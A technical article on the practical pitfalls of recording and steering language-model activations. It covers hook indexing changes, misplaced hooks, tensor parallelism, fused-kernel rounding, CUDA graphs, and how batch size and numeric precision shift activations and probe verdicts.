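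On a bare tensor, `[0]` selects the first prompt because prompts are the first dimension. With four prompts of ten tokens each and vectors of 4,096 numbers, common expressions changed as follows.

| Code in the hook | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | 4 × 10 × 4,096: all prompts | 10 × 4,096: the first prompt |
| `output[0][-1]` | 10 × 4,096: the last prompt | 4,096: the first prompt's last token |
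| `output[0].mean(dim=1)` | 4 × 4,096: an average vector per prompt | 10: an average number per token |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | 4 × 4,096: each prompt's last token | 10: the last coordinate of each token |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | 4 × 4,096: each prompt's last token | Error: too many indices |

Only the last expression fails visibly, though the others may cause an error later if other code checks the shape. A test on a single prompt can miss the problem. The old code gave an array of 1 × 10 × 4,096, which many scripts reduce to 10 × 4,096 with `squeeze(0)`. The new code gives 10 × 4,096 from the start, and `squeeze(0)` doesn't change it. The script is therefore still correct for one prompt, but it drops every prompt after the first in a batch.

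The change also affects interventions. A hook that ran `output[0].add_(v)` used to steer every prompt in the batch. After the update it steered only the first, so in a batch of four the average effect would fall to about a quarter of its former size. A researcher could easily mistake this for a weak steering vector.

Dumas handles both cases in nnterp with an accessor, `layers_output[i]`, which always reads or sets the tensor. The underlying `layers[i].output` can still be a tensor or a tuple. In a hand-written hook, the equivalent is `h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output`, followed by a check that `h` has the expected numbers of prompts, tokens and coordinates.

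Updates that remove something cause less trouble, because the researcher gets an error message instead of a plausible but wrong array. For example, *Release v5.6.0*, another copy of Hugging Face's release notes, warns that code calling `self.rotary_fn` inside an attention module will break.

### Vectors with the right shape from the wrong place

Every vector in the residual stream has the same width, and so does everything that attention and the MLP add to it, so you can't determine which one a hook read by checking its shape.

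The simplest way to misplace a hook is to miscount layers. Entry 0 of Hugging Face's list of hidden states is the embedding, while `layers[0]` is the first layer, so entry 20 matches a hook on `layers[19]`. vLLM's example command for Qwen3-8B extracts layers 3, 18, 33 and 36. The model has 36 layers, so its module indices stop at 35, and the command's numbers must follow the same convention as the Hugging Face list.

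In Hugging Face's Llama and GPT-2 code, the last entry in the list of hidden states is the output of the final normalisation. The list omits the last layer's raw output, so a researcher who wants it has to put a hook on that layer. A logit lens that normalises every entry will normalise the last one twice, which can change the top token. For example, with RMSNorm and a learned scale of (2, 1), the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) after one normalisation and about (2.53, 0.63) after two.

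The list can also be incomplete if someone has replaced part of the model's code. The library finds the modules to record by their class, according to *model output tracing*, a copy of Hugging Face's documentation. If a researcher builds a model by hand with a replacement class, the recorder still searches for the original class until the researcher calls `patch_output_recorders`. The usual loading function, `from_pretrained`, calls it automatically.

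vLLM splits the residual stream in two. To save time, its Llama code combines each addition to the stream with the normalisation that follows, so a layer finishes before anything has added its MLP output. The layer returns a pair of tensors:

output[0] = mₙ

output[1] = xₙ₋₁ + aₙ

The residual stream xₙ is their sum. A hook that takes `output[0]` out of habit gets only the MLP's contribution, the same mistake that the GPT-2 user made in Hugging Face's code. The hook should compute the sum immediately, because vLLM's GPU kernel for the combined step overwrites both input tensors, and saved references would point to different values by the end of the pass.

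Some models have no residual stream between attention and the MLP. In GPT-J, both components read the same normalised input, and the layer adds their outputs together:

xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + attention(norm(xₙ₋₁)) + MLP(norm(xₙ₋₁))

A researcher can still compute xₙ₋₁ + aₙ, but GPT-J never uses that vector, so patching it doesn't correspond to changing anything the model computes. Uniform module names can hide this difference. nnterp uses the names `self_attn` and `mlp` for both GPT-J and Llama, although of the two, only Llama's MLP reads the result of attention.

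Written descriptions of hook locations can be ambiguous too. Desai and colleagues say that they inject steering vectors after layer normalisation and also that they add them to the attention output, but these are different places in Llama. A description is much less ambiguous if it gives the module's full path in the code and says whether the hook read the module's input or output. *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a Hugging Face tool that logs a slice of the input and output of every module call in a forward pass. When the path is unclear, a researcher can search this log for the vector.

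### Activations split across devices

Large models often need several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of each large weight matrix. Llama-3.1-8B's MLP has 14,336 intermediate values, so with four GPUs each one computes 3,584 of them. A hook at that point on one GPU reads only a quarter of the values, which you can see from the array's shape.

A wrong reading is harder to notice at the next step because the vector has its full size. Each GPU multiplies its 3,584 values by its part of the second matrix and gets a vector with all 4,096 coordinates, but each coordinate is only a partial sum. An operation called all-reduce then adds the four vectors and gives each GPU the total. If the partial sums for one coordinate are 3, −1, 4 and 2, the MLP's output for that coordinate is 8, but a hook placed before the all-reduce reads only one of the four partial sums.

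Descriptions of how tensor parallelism handles the residual stream conflict. Desai and colleagues write that it shards hidden states across devices. The developers of vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for recording and steering activations in vLLM, say that every GPU in a tensor-parallel group has an identical copy after the all-reduce. The second account better fits both the usual scheme and the vectors that Desai and colleagues record, which have the model's full width. However, some engines also divide the residual stream by token to save memory, so it is worth comparing the values on different GPUs before relying on those from one.

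vLLM-Lens records from a single GPU in each group but applies steering on all of them. If only one copy received the steering vector, the GPUs would compute their next partial sums from different inputs, and the total would match neither the steered model nor the original. Adding the vector on all four GPUs before an all-reduce is also wrong, because the total then contains it four times.

Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different GPUs, so a hook on layer 40 has to run in the process that holds that layer.

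### Finding one request's rows in a mixed batch

Hugging Face models usually receive a rectangular batch, with one dimension for prompts and another for tokens. vLLM lays the tokens of all active requests end to end in a single array. It also uses dynamic batching, so the set of requests can change at every forward pass, and vLLM may process the prompt of one request while generating replies to others.

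Suppose requests A and C are each generating a token while B processes a five-token prompt. The array has seven rows. vLLM-Lens reads two pieces of vLLM's own bookkeeping to divide them up:

```
req_ids         = [A, B, C]
query_start_loc = [0, 1, 6, 7]

for i in range(3):
    rows = x[query_start_loc[i] : query_start_loc[i+1]]
    saved[req_ids[i]].append(rows.clone())
```

Row 0 belongs to A, rows 1 to 5 to B and row 6 to C. If A finishes on this pass, the next pass might have only two rows, with B in row 0 and C in row 1. A hook that always read row 0 would join A's activation to B's and return a smooth-looking series of vectors from two unrelated conversations. A steering hook with the same fault would alter another user's reply.

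vLLM-Lens moves each request's rows to the CPU's memory, compresses them without loss and returns them when the request ends. It also has to trim the recording, since vLLM's scheduler can run past the point where a reply stops. Because it handles each request separately, a researcher can steer one request and record another in the same batch.

vLLM-Lens's developers tested it by generating 1,000 replies with OPT-30B while recording one layer at every token. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording, but 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers acknowledge that they had tuned it on the same computing cluster, which may favour it. The plug-in is also less flexible than TransformerLens or NNsight, since it initially offers access only to the residual stream.

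vLLM's built-in extraction avoids the problem of assigning rows by writing a separate file for each request, with the token numbers stored beside the hidden states. It saves only the prompt's tokens, however, so it can't replace vLLM-Lens for studying replies.

### Symptoms and quick tests

Most of these errors leave a recognisable pattern, and a test on a few short prompts is usually enough to find them.

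| Error | Symptom | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental return value | Attaching the hook changes the model's output | Compare the logits with and without the hook |
| Hook bypassed, or attached twice | Missing or duplicate recordings | Count how often the hook fires in one pass |
| Reading after steering | The steering vector appears in the reading | Set the steering strength to 0 and read again |
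| Saved reference overwritten | Several layers give identical values | Save a clone as well and compare the two after the pass |
| Unfinished copy | Zeros, old values or results that vary between runs | Repeat with an ordinary blocking copy |
| Tensor indexed like a tuple | The prompt dimension is missing | Run three prompts and check the shape |
| Final normalisation included | Vector length jumps at the last entry | Normalise the last layer's output and compare it with the entry |
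| Only part of the residual stream read | Vector lengths don't follow the running total | Compare the reading with the input to the next layer |
| Parallel attention and MLP | The supposed mid-layer vector is not the input to any module | Alter the attention output and see whether that layer's MLP output changes |
| Partial sum on one GPU | Right shape, but each GPU has different values | Compare the GPUs, then compare with a single-GPU run |
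| Wrong rows in a mixed batch | Readings change greatly with server load | Run the request alone and then among others |

In the parallel case, the MLP output should change in Llama and stay the same in GPT-J. In the final test, small differences are normal because the batch affects rounding, but reading another request's rows produces differences about as large as those between unrelated prompts.

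Changing a single token gives a sharper test of row assignment. In a model that reads from left to right, a token can affect only its own position and later ones in the same request. Suppose the researcher replaces the third token of B's prompt in the seven-row example, keeps the prompt at five tokens and reads the residual stream after a middle layer. Rows 3, 4 and 5 should change, while rows 0, 1, 2 and 6 should stay the same. If the hook is reading the embedding by mistake, only row 3 will change. If a row that the tool labels as C's changes, the tool has assigned that row to the wrong request.

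## When recording a value changes the computation

A hook that reads the correct value and returns nothing can still change the model's output. To copy a value, a tool needs it in GPU memory, but fast inference code is designed to keep many values out of that memory. Recording one of those values can require running the model with different kernels, which may round differently.

### An extra rounding inside a fused kernel

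Moving data to and from GPU memory takes far longer than simple arithmetic. When a model applies two operations in a row, separate kernels write the intermediate result to memory in bf16 and read it back. A fused kernel usually keeps the intermediate result in fp32 inside the processor and rounds to bf16 only when it stores the final result.

Suppose the intermediate is 1.003 and the next operation multiplies it by 100.

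| | Intermediate | Product | Stored in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused kernel | 1.003 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Hook between the two operations | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |

Without the hook, the exact result of 100.3 rounds to 100.5, because neighbouring bf16 numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart. With the hook, the GPU has to store the intermediate value, 1.003, first. Just above 1, the gap between bf16 numbers is about 0.0078, so 1.003 rounds to 1.0 and the model continues from there. The final result is then 100, which is off by 0.3 instead of 0.2. In other cases, the extra rounding can happen to bring the result closer to the exact answer.

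In fp32, the same hook still splits the kernel, but this does no harm because the stored number keeps all the digits it had inside the kernel.

Engineers write some fused kernels by hand, and others come from `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, which traces the model's code and generates kernels that combine neighbouring operations. When it fuses two bf16 operations, it normally leaves out the rounding between them, whereas uncompiled PyTorch keeps it. A hook in the middle of a fused pair can therefore bring a compiled model's arithmetic closer to that of the uncompiled model. The hooked run may then match Hugging Face's ordinary code more closely than it matches the server whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

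### Which hooks changed the output of Qwen3-0.6B

Yu and colleagues tested this effect with DMI-Lib, their tool for recording internal values in Hugging Face's library and vLLM. Instead of attaching a callback to a module, the user inserts a small module, HookPoint, into the model's own code:

```
x = self.up_proj(x)
x = self.hook_point(x)    # copies x, then returns it unchanged
x = self.act(x)
```

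HookPoint can sit between any two operations in the PyTorch code, including inside a module. When the model reaches it, a custom operator starts a GPU kernel that copies the value `x` into a reserved GPU buffer. The model continues with the original `x` without waiting for the CPU. Once the copy is complete, the GPU marks it as ready. A background thread on the CPU then collects it and matches it with the request, the tokens and the hook name.

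HookPoint never modifies `x`, but Yu and colleagues point out that it acts as a barrier. The compiler can't optimise across it, and `x` must exist in GPU memory in the model's storage format when the copy starts. They compared the output of Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM with and without individual hooks, bit for bit. In bf16, the results included these:

| Value copied by the hook | Model output in bf16 |
|---|---|
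| Token numbers | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Changed |
| Values, head outputs and attention output | Identical |
| Attention scores and weights | No access |
| MLP input, inner activations and output | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical |

In fp32, every hook that could access its value left the output unchanged, including hooks on the residual stream and on the normalisations inside each layer. This fits the extra-rounding explanation.

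Yu and colleagues attribute the changed outputs to disrupted fusion. Qwen3's architecture may explain why this affects queries and keys but not values. The model normalises each query and key and then applies the rotary position encoding. A compiler can fuse these small operations, and a hook partway through them adds a rounding step. Values go straight from their projection into attention. If this explanation is right, a hook after the rotation should be safer, because the attention kernel loads its inputs from memory anyway.

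For the same reason, the residual stream is worth testing in bf16 on any new model. A hook there may separate the addition and normalisation that engines such as vLLM combine.

The results come from one small dense model on one engine, and the table marks where the output changed but not by how much. A different model or a new version of the compiler may fuse other operations, so the table suggests where recording might change the output but doesn't guarantee that recording elsewhere is safe.

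The set of active hooks can also affect the recorded values. In DMI-Lib, a disabled HookPoint adds no copy kernel to the GPU program, so the GPU runs a different program when recording only the MLP than when recording both the MLP and the queries. In bf16, a hook on the queries in layer 5 could slightly alter what an MLP hook reads in layer 6. Researchers should therefore record only the values the analysis needs and save the list of active hooks with the data.

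### Why attention weights never reach memory

No hook in the table could read the attention scores or weights. In a prompt of N tokens, each head compares every query with every key, which gives an N × N array. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the scores in bf16 would take up about 16 GB per layer, or about 524 GB for the whole model.

FlashAttention, the fused kernel that most serving engines use in some form, gets the attention output without storing this array. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *ORIGAMI*, set out the procedure. For each query, the kernel works through the keys and values in blocks small enough to fit in fast on-chip memory. It keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials (ℓ) and a running weighted sum of the value vectors (o). For a new block with scores s and values v, it computes

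m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = exp(m − m′) ℓ + Σ exp(s − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′) o + Σ exp(s − m′) v

The factor exp(m − m′) rescales the old totals when a larger score turns up. After the last block, o/ℓ is the attention output.

Suppose a kernel processes four keys, with scores 1, 3, 4 and 2, in blocks of two. After the first block, m is 3 and ℓ is exp(−2) + 1 ≈ 1.14, so the second key has 1/1.14 ≈ 88% of the weight so far. The second block raises m to 4 and ℓ to about 1.55, which reduces the second key's final weight to exp(3 − 4)/1.55, or about 24%. But by then the kernel has already added that key's value vector to o and discarded its score, so the final weights never all exist in a form that a hook could copy.

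A researcher who wants the attention weights can switch the model to eager attention, as nnterp does, but this changes the rounding. In bf16, Hugging Face's eager code rounds the scores before the softmax and the weights after it, whereas FlashAttention keeps the scores in fp32 and divides by the softmax denominator only at the end. For example, the eager code rounds a score of 12.03 to 12, which lowers its exponential by about 3%. The attention output changes slightly, and so does everything computed from it. If the researcher records the residual stream in the same run as the attention weights, both readings describe the model under eager attention.

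For many questions the difference is harmless. Yu and colleagues used eager attention to record every attention weight in Qwen3-0.6B for a 17-token prompt. They found a head in which repeated names attend to their first occurrence, and another in which every token attends to the first token. Patterns that strong shouldn't depend on tiny differences in the scores. It is riskier to use such a run to decide which of two nearly equal weights is larger, or to explain the exact tokens a deployed model generated.

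### Getting attention weights without eager attention

One alternative is to save the queries and keys and compute the attention weights later. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses this method to study how models that search for information attend to earlier text. A hook on the inputs of every full-attention module in vLLM saved the queries and keys while the model processed the text of each agent's run in a single pass. One pass was enough to compute attention from any position because a token's query and key depend only on that token and earlier ones. For one model that needed two GPUs, each GPU saved the queries and keys for its own heads, and the two sets were joined afterwards.

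This saves a lot of space. For the 16,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's queries and keys take up about 164 MB, a hundredth of the size of the scores. The saved data can be even smaller when an analysis needs only a few heads. *vLLM Hook v1* gives an example configuration for detecting prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model. It lists 41 heads and saves only the last token's query, so the later computation needs one row of weights per head.

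Recomputed attention weights may differ slightly from those the fused kernel used, because the arithmetic is done in a different order. The code that recomputes them also has to reproduce the model's scaling, its mask and the sharing of keys between heads. The hook's position matters too, since recording queries and keys was the only kind of hook in Yu and colleagues' table that changed the output. The search-agent study read the inputs of the attention module, after the rotation, which should avoid splitting the chain before it.

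Blum and colleagues instead modified the attention kernel. Their version, FlashInspect, exports each attention weight above a threshold the user sets. As it processes the keys, it keeps any key whose share of the weight so far is at least the threshold. A key's share can only fall as more keys arrive, so the kernel can't miss a key that finishes above the threshold. A second kernel then computes the final weights and removes the keys that have dropped below it.

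With a threshold of 30%, the second key in the example above passes the first check with a weight of 88% but drops out at the end, when its weight is 24%. Only the third key is left, with a final weight of 64%. Weights sum to 100%, so at most three keys per query can reach the threshold, however long the prompt is. More than three can pass the first check, so FlashInspect reserves extra space for them and flags the result as incomplete if the space runs out. Blum and colleagues never saw it run out in their experiments.

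The threshold also limits what FlashInspect can show. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001, which is below the threshold, so the exported list is empty. FlashInspect works well for studying heads that concentrate on a few tokens, but studying diffuse attention requires the saved queries and keys or a run with eager attention.

### Why a hook may never run under a CUDA graph

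Serving engines can also skip the Python code in ordinary hooks. The CPU takes a little time to start each GPU kernel, and one decode step can involve hundreds of short kernels. To avoid these delays, an engine captures the sequence once as a CUDA graph and replays it at later steps without running the model's Python code, including any hooks. Shapes and memory addresses are fixed at capture, so the engine captures graphs for several batch sizes and pads each batch to fit one. Five requests might run on a graph made for eight, and a recording tool has to ignore the three rows of padding.

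A PyTorch hook is a Python function. Suppose a researcher attaches a hook containing the line `saved.append(out.clone())` before the engine records the graph. During recording, Python runs the line once, which adds one entry to the list, and the graph includes the GPU's copy operation. On each replay, the GPU repeats the copy into the same memory, but the hook doesn't run, so nothing is appended. After 50 more tokens, the list still has one entry, which holds only the latest value. A hook attached after recording never runs during replay. A hook that calls `.cpu()` usually makes the recording fail with an error, which is easy to notice.

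`torch.compile` traces hooks that are already in place when it compiles the model, but by default it may ignore hooks added later. If a hook contains code that the compiler can't trace, the compiler may split the program there and return to Python between the parts, so no fused kernel can span the split.

The usual workaround is to run the engine in eager mode, in which Python starts every kernel and hooks fire normally. Eager mode is a separate setting from eager attention, so vLLM in eager mode still uses a fused attention kernel, and hooks still can't read the attention weights.

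Eager mode can change the output even with no hook attached. In vLLM, it turns off `torch.compile`, which removes the compiler's fused kernels and restores the rounding between operations. Without CUDA graphs, vLLM also stops padding its batches, and the change in batch shape can affect rounding too. Replaying a CUDA graph doesn't itself change the output, since it runs the same kernels in the same order.

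Blum and colleagues found that, when steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NNsight increased the time between tokens by 154% and TransformerLens by 443% compared with plain vLLM. They attribute most of the slowdown to the CPU starting each kernel separately.

### Recording inside the graph

Newer tools make the copy part of the graph. DMI-Lib installs its HookPoints when vLLM loads the model, before the engine records the graph, so each replay repeats the copies. ProjectDMX's *DMI* shows that users currently have to disable vLLM's cache of compiled code for this to work.

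Yu and colleagues measured how much the design helps by replacing the GPU copy with Python callbacks. The overhead on Qwen3-1.7B in Hugging Face's library rose from 1.4% to 22% for prefill and from 5% to 64% for decode. Nearly all the overhead with callbacks came from slower computation, not from moving data to the CPU.

*vLLM Hook v1* reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and records the copy operations in the graph by default. Users can still choose ordinary PyTorch hooks, but these run only in eager mode. The previous version relied on hooks that prevented graph replay. Yu and colleagues found that, at one request per second, its median wait for the first token was 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM's, but this result doesn't apply to the redesigned version.

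Blum and colleagues' system, ORIGAMI, compiles whole monitoring and steering programs into vLLM's graph. A user specifies the layers, the position within each layer and any condition for acting. One program compares the activation after layer 12 with a stored vector, and adds a refusal vector in later layers if the two are similar enough. An operator can switch a program off by disabling its part of the graph, without restarting the server.

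vLLM's own extraction feature takes advantage of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check. Some draft models need the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a route for passing them on. The feature adds a dummy draft model, which writes the hidden states it receives into its own KV cache and does no attention.

The developers of these tools, and of *vLLM-Lens*, have published much more about speed than about whether the output stays the same.

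| Source and tool | Published test of unchanged output | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, DMI-Lib | Bitwise comparison by hook placement on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4% to 6.8% overhead in offline runs |
| Blum and colleagues, ORIGAMI | One statement that the tokens are identical without steering | 1.84% average slowdown; 5.2% less throughput with FlashInspect |
| *vLLM Hook v1* | None | "Small", with no figure |
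| vLLM, built-in extraction | None | None |
| *vLLM-Lens* | None | About 20% slower |

Yu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, partly because they report the placements that failed. Identical tokens are a weaker standard than identical bits. If a hook lowers the top logit from 12.5 to 12.4375 and the runner-up is at 9, greedy decoding still picks the same token, even though the activations that produced it have changed. Blum and colleagues state their result in one sentence and don't give the number of prompts or say whether the test covered FlashInspect.

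They also acknowledge that some programs break up fused operations, which they describe as a loss of speed. In bf16, breaking up these operations can also change the rounding. ORIGAMI doesn't yet restore the fused kernels when an operator switches such a program off, so the model may keep using the altered arithmetic even when nothing is recording. For an exact reference run, it would be safer to start vLLM without ORIGAMI.

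IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the project page for vLLM Hook, reports that hidden states from the earlier version are "numerically equivalent" to those from vLLM's built-in feature. This is useful evidence that both tools read the same value. It doesn't show that either tool leaves the model's output unchanged, because two recorders that disturb the model in the same way would also record matching values.

A hook can add little overhead and still change the output. DMI-Lib is fast, but its hooks on queries and keys change the bf16 result. A large slowdown is still a useful warning, because it often means the hook has forced the engine to stop using its graphs or compiled code.

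A recorder can change the output by using memory, without changing any kernel. On an 80 GB GPU with a compiled Qwen3-14B, Yu and colleagues could fit 124 requests in a batch without recording and 116 with DMI-Lib. In Blum and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a set of sparse autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, and the server handled about 35 requests at a time instead of about 50. Batch size can affect rounding, so a busy server may give different results with a recorder on, even if the recorder's hooks all passed a bitwise test on their own. To isolate the effect of the hooks, researchers need to send the same requests in the same batches with the recorder on and off.

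## What precision and batch size do to the readings

Even when a recorder doesn't change the model's arithmetic, the activations it records can differ between runs if the batch size or number format changes. In 16-bit formats, these differences are typically about 1% of an activation's length or less. They almost never change a probe's classification when the text is fixed, but they often change which text the model generates.

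### How the batch sets the order of a sum

A graphics processor has many units that work in parallel, and a kernel runs fastest when all of them are busy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of a kernel that adds up the four numbers in each row of a batch, using two units. If the batch has one row, the second unit would be idle, so the kernel splits the row between them and then combines the halves. If the batch has four rows, each unit can take whole rows and add them from left to right. The same row a, b, c, d therefore goes through two different sums:

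batch of one: (a + b) + (c + d)

batch of four: ((a + b) + c) + d

Rounding can make the two orders give different results, as it did for 256, 1 and 1 in bf16. Keeping the totals in fp32 makes the difference much smaller, but a model computes millions of such sums for every token.

Splitting sums this way is called Split-K in matrix multiplication kernels and Split-KV in attention kernels, which divide one request's keys and values. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reproduces code from a kernel in which the batch size determines the number of splits, and therefore which numbers each split adds together. *Detent* (2026) lists other ways the batch can affect the computation. FlashAttention-3 also sets its block size based on the batch, a common kernel for mixture-of-experts models uses settings that depend on the number of tokens, and the all-reduce between GPUs uses an algorithm that depends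 on the number of bytes.

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result, bit for bit, regardless of the batch's size or other contents. Zhao and colleagues list the standard kernels for matrix multiplication, softmax and RMSNorm as not batch-invariant. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes giving up Split-K in most cases because Split-K cannot guarantee batch invariance.

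The same standard kernels do have a weaker property, position invariance, which means that moving a request to another row doesn't change its result if the batch keeps the same shape. Other requests therefore affect a reading through the batch's shape, and their words mostly have no effect. Zhao and colleagues found two exceptions in their own system, attention with Split-KV and one type of all-reduce, where a request's position in the batch can also change its result.

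A 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributes varying outputs mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. The lab rejects the popular explanation that the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, on the grounds that a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which unit finishes first. Running a prompt twice at the same batch size is therefore a poor test of stability, because the two runs may agree exactly and still differ from a third run in a larger batch.

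### The margin rule

Rounding changes a decision only if it moves the options by more than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for greedy decoding. Let a be the token with the highest logit z(a) in one run, and let Δz be the change in a logit between that run and another. The second run picks a different token if and only if some token b satisfies

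Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

Suppose the two highest logits are 7.40 for token a and 7.37 for token b, a gap of 0.03. Raising both by 0.5 leaves a on top. Lowering a by 0.02 and raising b by 0.02 puts b on top, because their difference changes by 0.04, which is more than the gap. If every logit moves by less than half the gap, the top token cannot change. If two logits tie for highest, the program's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen.

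Du and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is simple algebra, but how often the gap is small enough has to be measured. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, once in bf16 and once in fp16, and the outputs differed on 59. Logits typically differed by about 0.026 between the two formats. At the first differing token, the gap between the top two candidates averaged 0.039, compared with 5.7 at comparable points in the outputs that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two were exactly tied. Ties are common in bf16 because it can only represent logits between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625.

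Some of that contrast is built into the comparison, since a token can change only where the gap is small. The residual stream measurements are more informative. By the last layer, the two formats' residual streams were slightly further apart in the outputs that agreed (1.14) than in those that diverged (1.02). The size of the rounding error in a model's activations is therefore a poor predictor of whether its output will change.

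The rule also applies to other all-or-nothing choices. For a probe, the gap is the distance between its score and the threshold. In a mixture-of-experts model, it is the distance between the router's scores for the lowest-ranked expert it selects and the highest-ranked one it leaves out.

### How far the activations move

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Khatri measured how precision and batch size affect both activations and probes. Khatri tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16. The inputs were film-review sentences, text messages and questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and each model continued them greedily for 20 tokens. Khatri recorded the residual stream at four depths and four positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

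Khatri compared two recordings of the same vector by dividing the length of their difference by the length of the first. A value of 1% means a vector of length 100 has moved by a distance of 1. The medians at the last prompt token were as follows.

| What differs between the runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | No usable result |
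| Batch size, in bf16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Format, fp32 against bf16 | 1.0% (GPU also differs) | 0.85% (GPU also differs) | 0.44% |

The fp16 differences are about an eighth of the bf16 ones. Rounding alone would produce that ratio, because fp16 has three more mantissa bits and each extra bit halves the rounding error.

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly further (0.49%) than switching from fp32 to bf16 did (0.44%). An fp32 run has almost no rounding error, so comparing it with a bf16 run measures the bf16 run's error. Comparing two bf16 runs measures the difference between their errors, which would be about √2 × 0.44%, or 0.62%, if the errors were unrelated. The measured 0.49% suggests that the two runs share some of their rounding error.

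Khatri treats the Gemma result as limited evidence because it is the only one of the three comparisons that used the same GPU throughout. Du and colleagues provide some support from another model, TinyLlama. They report that its final hidden states differed by 1.05% between bf16 and fp16, and by 1.27% between batch sizes of 1 and 8 within one format. A researcher who matches the reference run's precision but not its batch size may therefore remove less than half of the discrepancy.

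The noise has no consistent direction. Khatri found that in bf16 and fp16, the distances between activations at batch sizes 4 and 8, 8 and 16, and 4 and 16 were about equal, as they would be if each batch size introduced its own random error. If a larger batch pushed activations steadily one way, the distance from 4 to 16 would be the sum of the other two. The noise also grew little with depth. Deeper layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third, so the model doesn't amplify rounding errors from layer to layer.

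Methods that depend on nearest neighbours are more sensitive to these changes. For each prompt, Khatri compared the ten closest other prompts in the two runs. In bf16, the overlap score was 0.95, where 1 means the lists are identical. The margin rule applies here too, because a small movement can reorder neighbours that were almost equally close.

### How often a probe's verdict changes

Khatri trained probes to classify the reviews as positive or negative and the messages as spam or not. Each probe was either linear or a network with one or three hidden layers, and was trained on activations in one format at batch size 4. One probe for every combination of model, task, format, depth, position and probe type would make 864, but the fp16 runs of Gemma were unusable, which left 768.

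In the most direct test, Khatri applied the same probe to activations from two runs on the same example and counted how often its classification changed. The table groups the examples by whether the two runs had generated the same tokens at the positions Khatri checked.

| Position the probe reads | All examples | Same tokens | Different tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
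| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the prompt, where both runs processed identical text, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. That average includes comparisons between fp32 runs, in which no verdicts changed. For a server that runs in bf16 with a varying batch size, the rate was 0.14%, or about one in 700.

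At token 20, the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tokens matched, at 0.15% when they did and 12.9% when they did not. Part of the 0.15% may come from text that diverged and then matched again between the positions Khatri checked.

Most of the rise from 3.75% to 12.87% in the fourth column comes from how the examples are grouped, not from instability that grows with time. An example counts as having different tokens if the runs disagree anywhere, but only a third of those examples had diverged by token 5. If the probe's verdict changed in the other two thirds at the same rate as in examples with identical tokens, then the rate among examples that had diverged by token 5 was already about 11%. When the text differs, the verdict changes roughly one time in eight or nine, so the column's rate rises as more examples diverge.

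The model's generated tokens are much less stable than the probes' classifications. Changing the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of examples, but only 0.14% of the classifications from probes at the same position. Khatri attributes this difference to the margins. Most scores from a binary probe are far from its single decision boundary, whereas the top two of more than 100,000 candidates for the next token are often nearly tied.

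In fp32, batch size had no effect on the tokens at any checked position in the 5,610 comparisons per model, and it changed none of the 201,960 probe verdicts. Llama's and Qwen's activations matched to the last bit at the prompt, but tiny differences appeared in all three models during generation. These differences were far too small to cross any margin in the study.

These rates are probably lower than those of a real safety monitor. Both tasks are easy, with probe accuracy at the prompt above 97% for spam, so few scores lie near the threshold. A monitor for rare misuse works on harder examples with a strict threshold. Batches of 4 to 16 are also small for a busy server, and larger batches may use different kernels. The two 8B models didn't fit on the smaller GPU in fp32, so the GPU also changed when they were compared between fp32 and the 16-bit formats. Khatri found similar results in the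 comparisons that kept the GPU the same. Each probe was trained only once, so we don't know how these changes compare with the effect of retraining a probe from another random seed.

### Why accuracy hides the changes

Going by accuracy alone, the probes at token 20 look almost perfectly stable, with an average change of 0.31 percentage points. Yet 2.76% of their verdicts changed, about nine times as many. Accuracy counts how many verdicts are right and ignores which ones. Suppose that b verdicts out of n are right only in the first run and c are right only in the second. For a yes-or-no probe,

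verdicts changed = (b + c) / n

change in accuracy = |b − c| / n

If 15 of 1,000 verdicts change in one direction (b) and 13 change in the other (c), 28 verdicts have changed but accuracy has moved by only 0.2 points. Rounding noise isn't biased in either direction, so b and c tend to be close. At token 20, Khatri counted 6,671 changes from the first class to the second and 6,813 from the second to the first.

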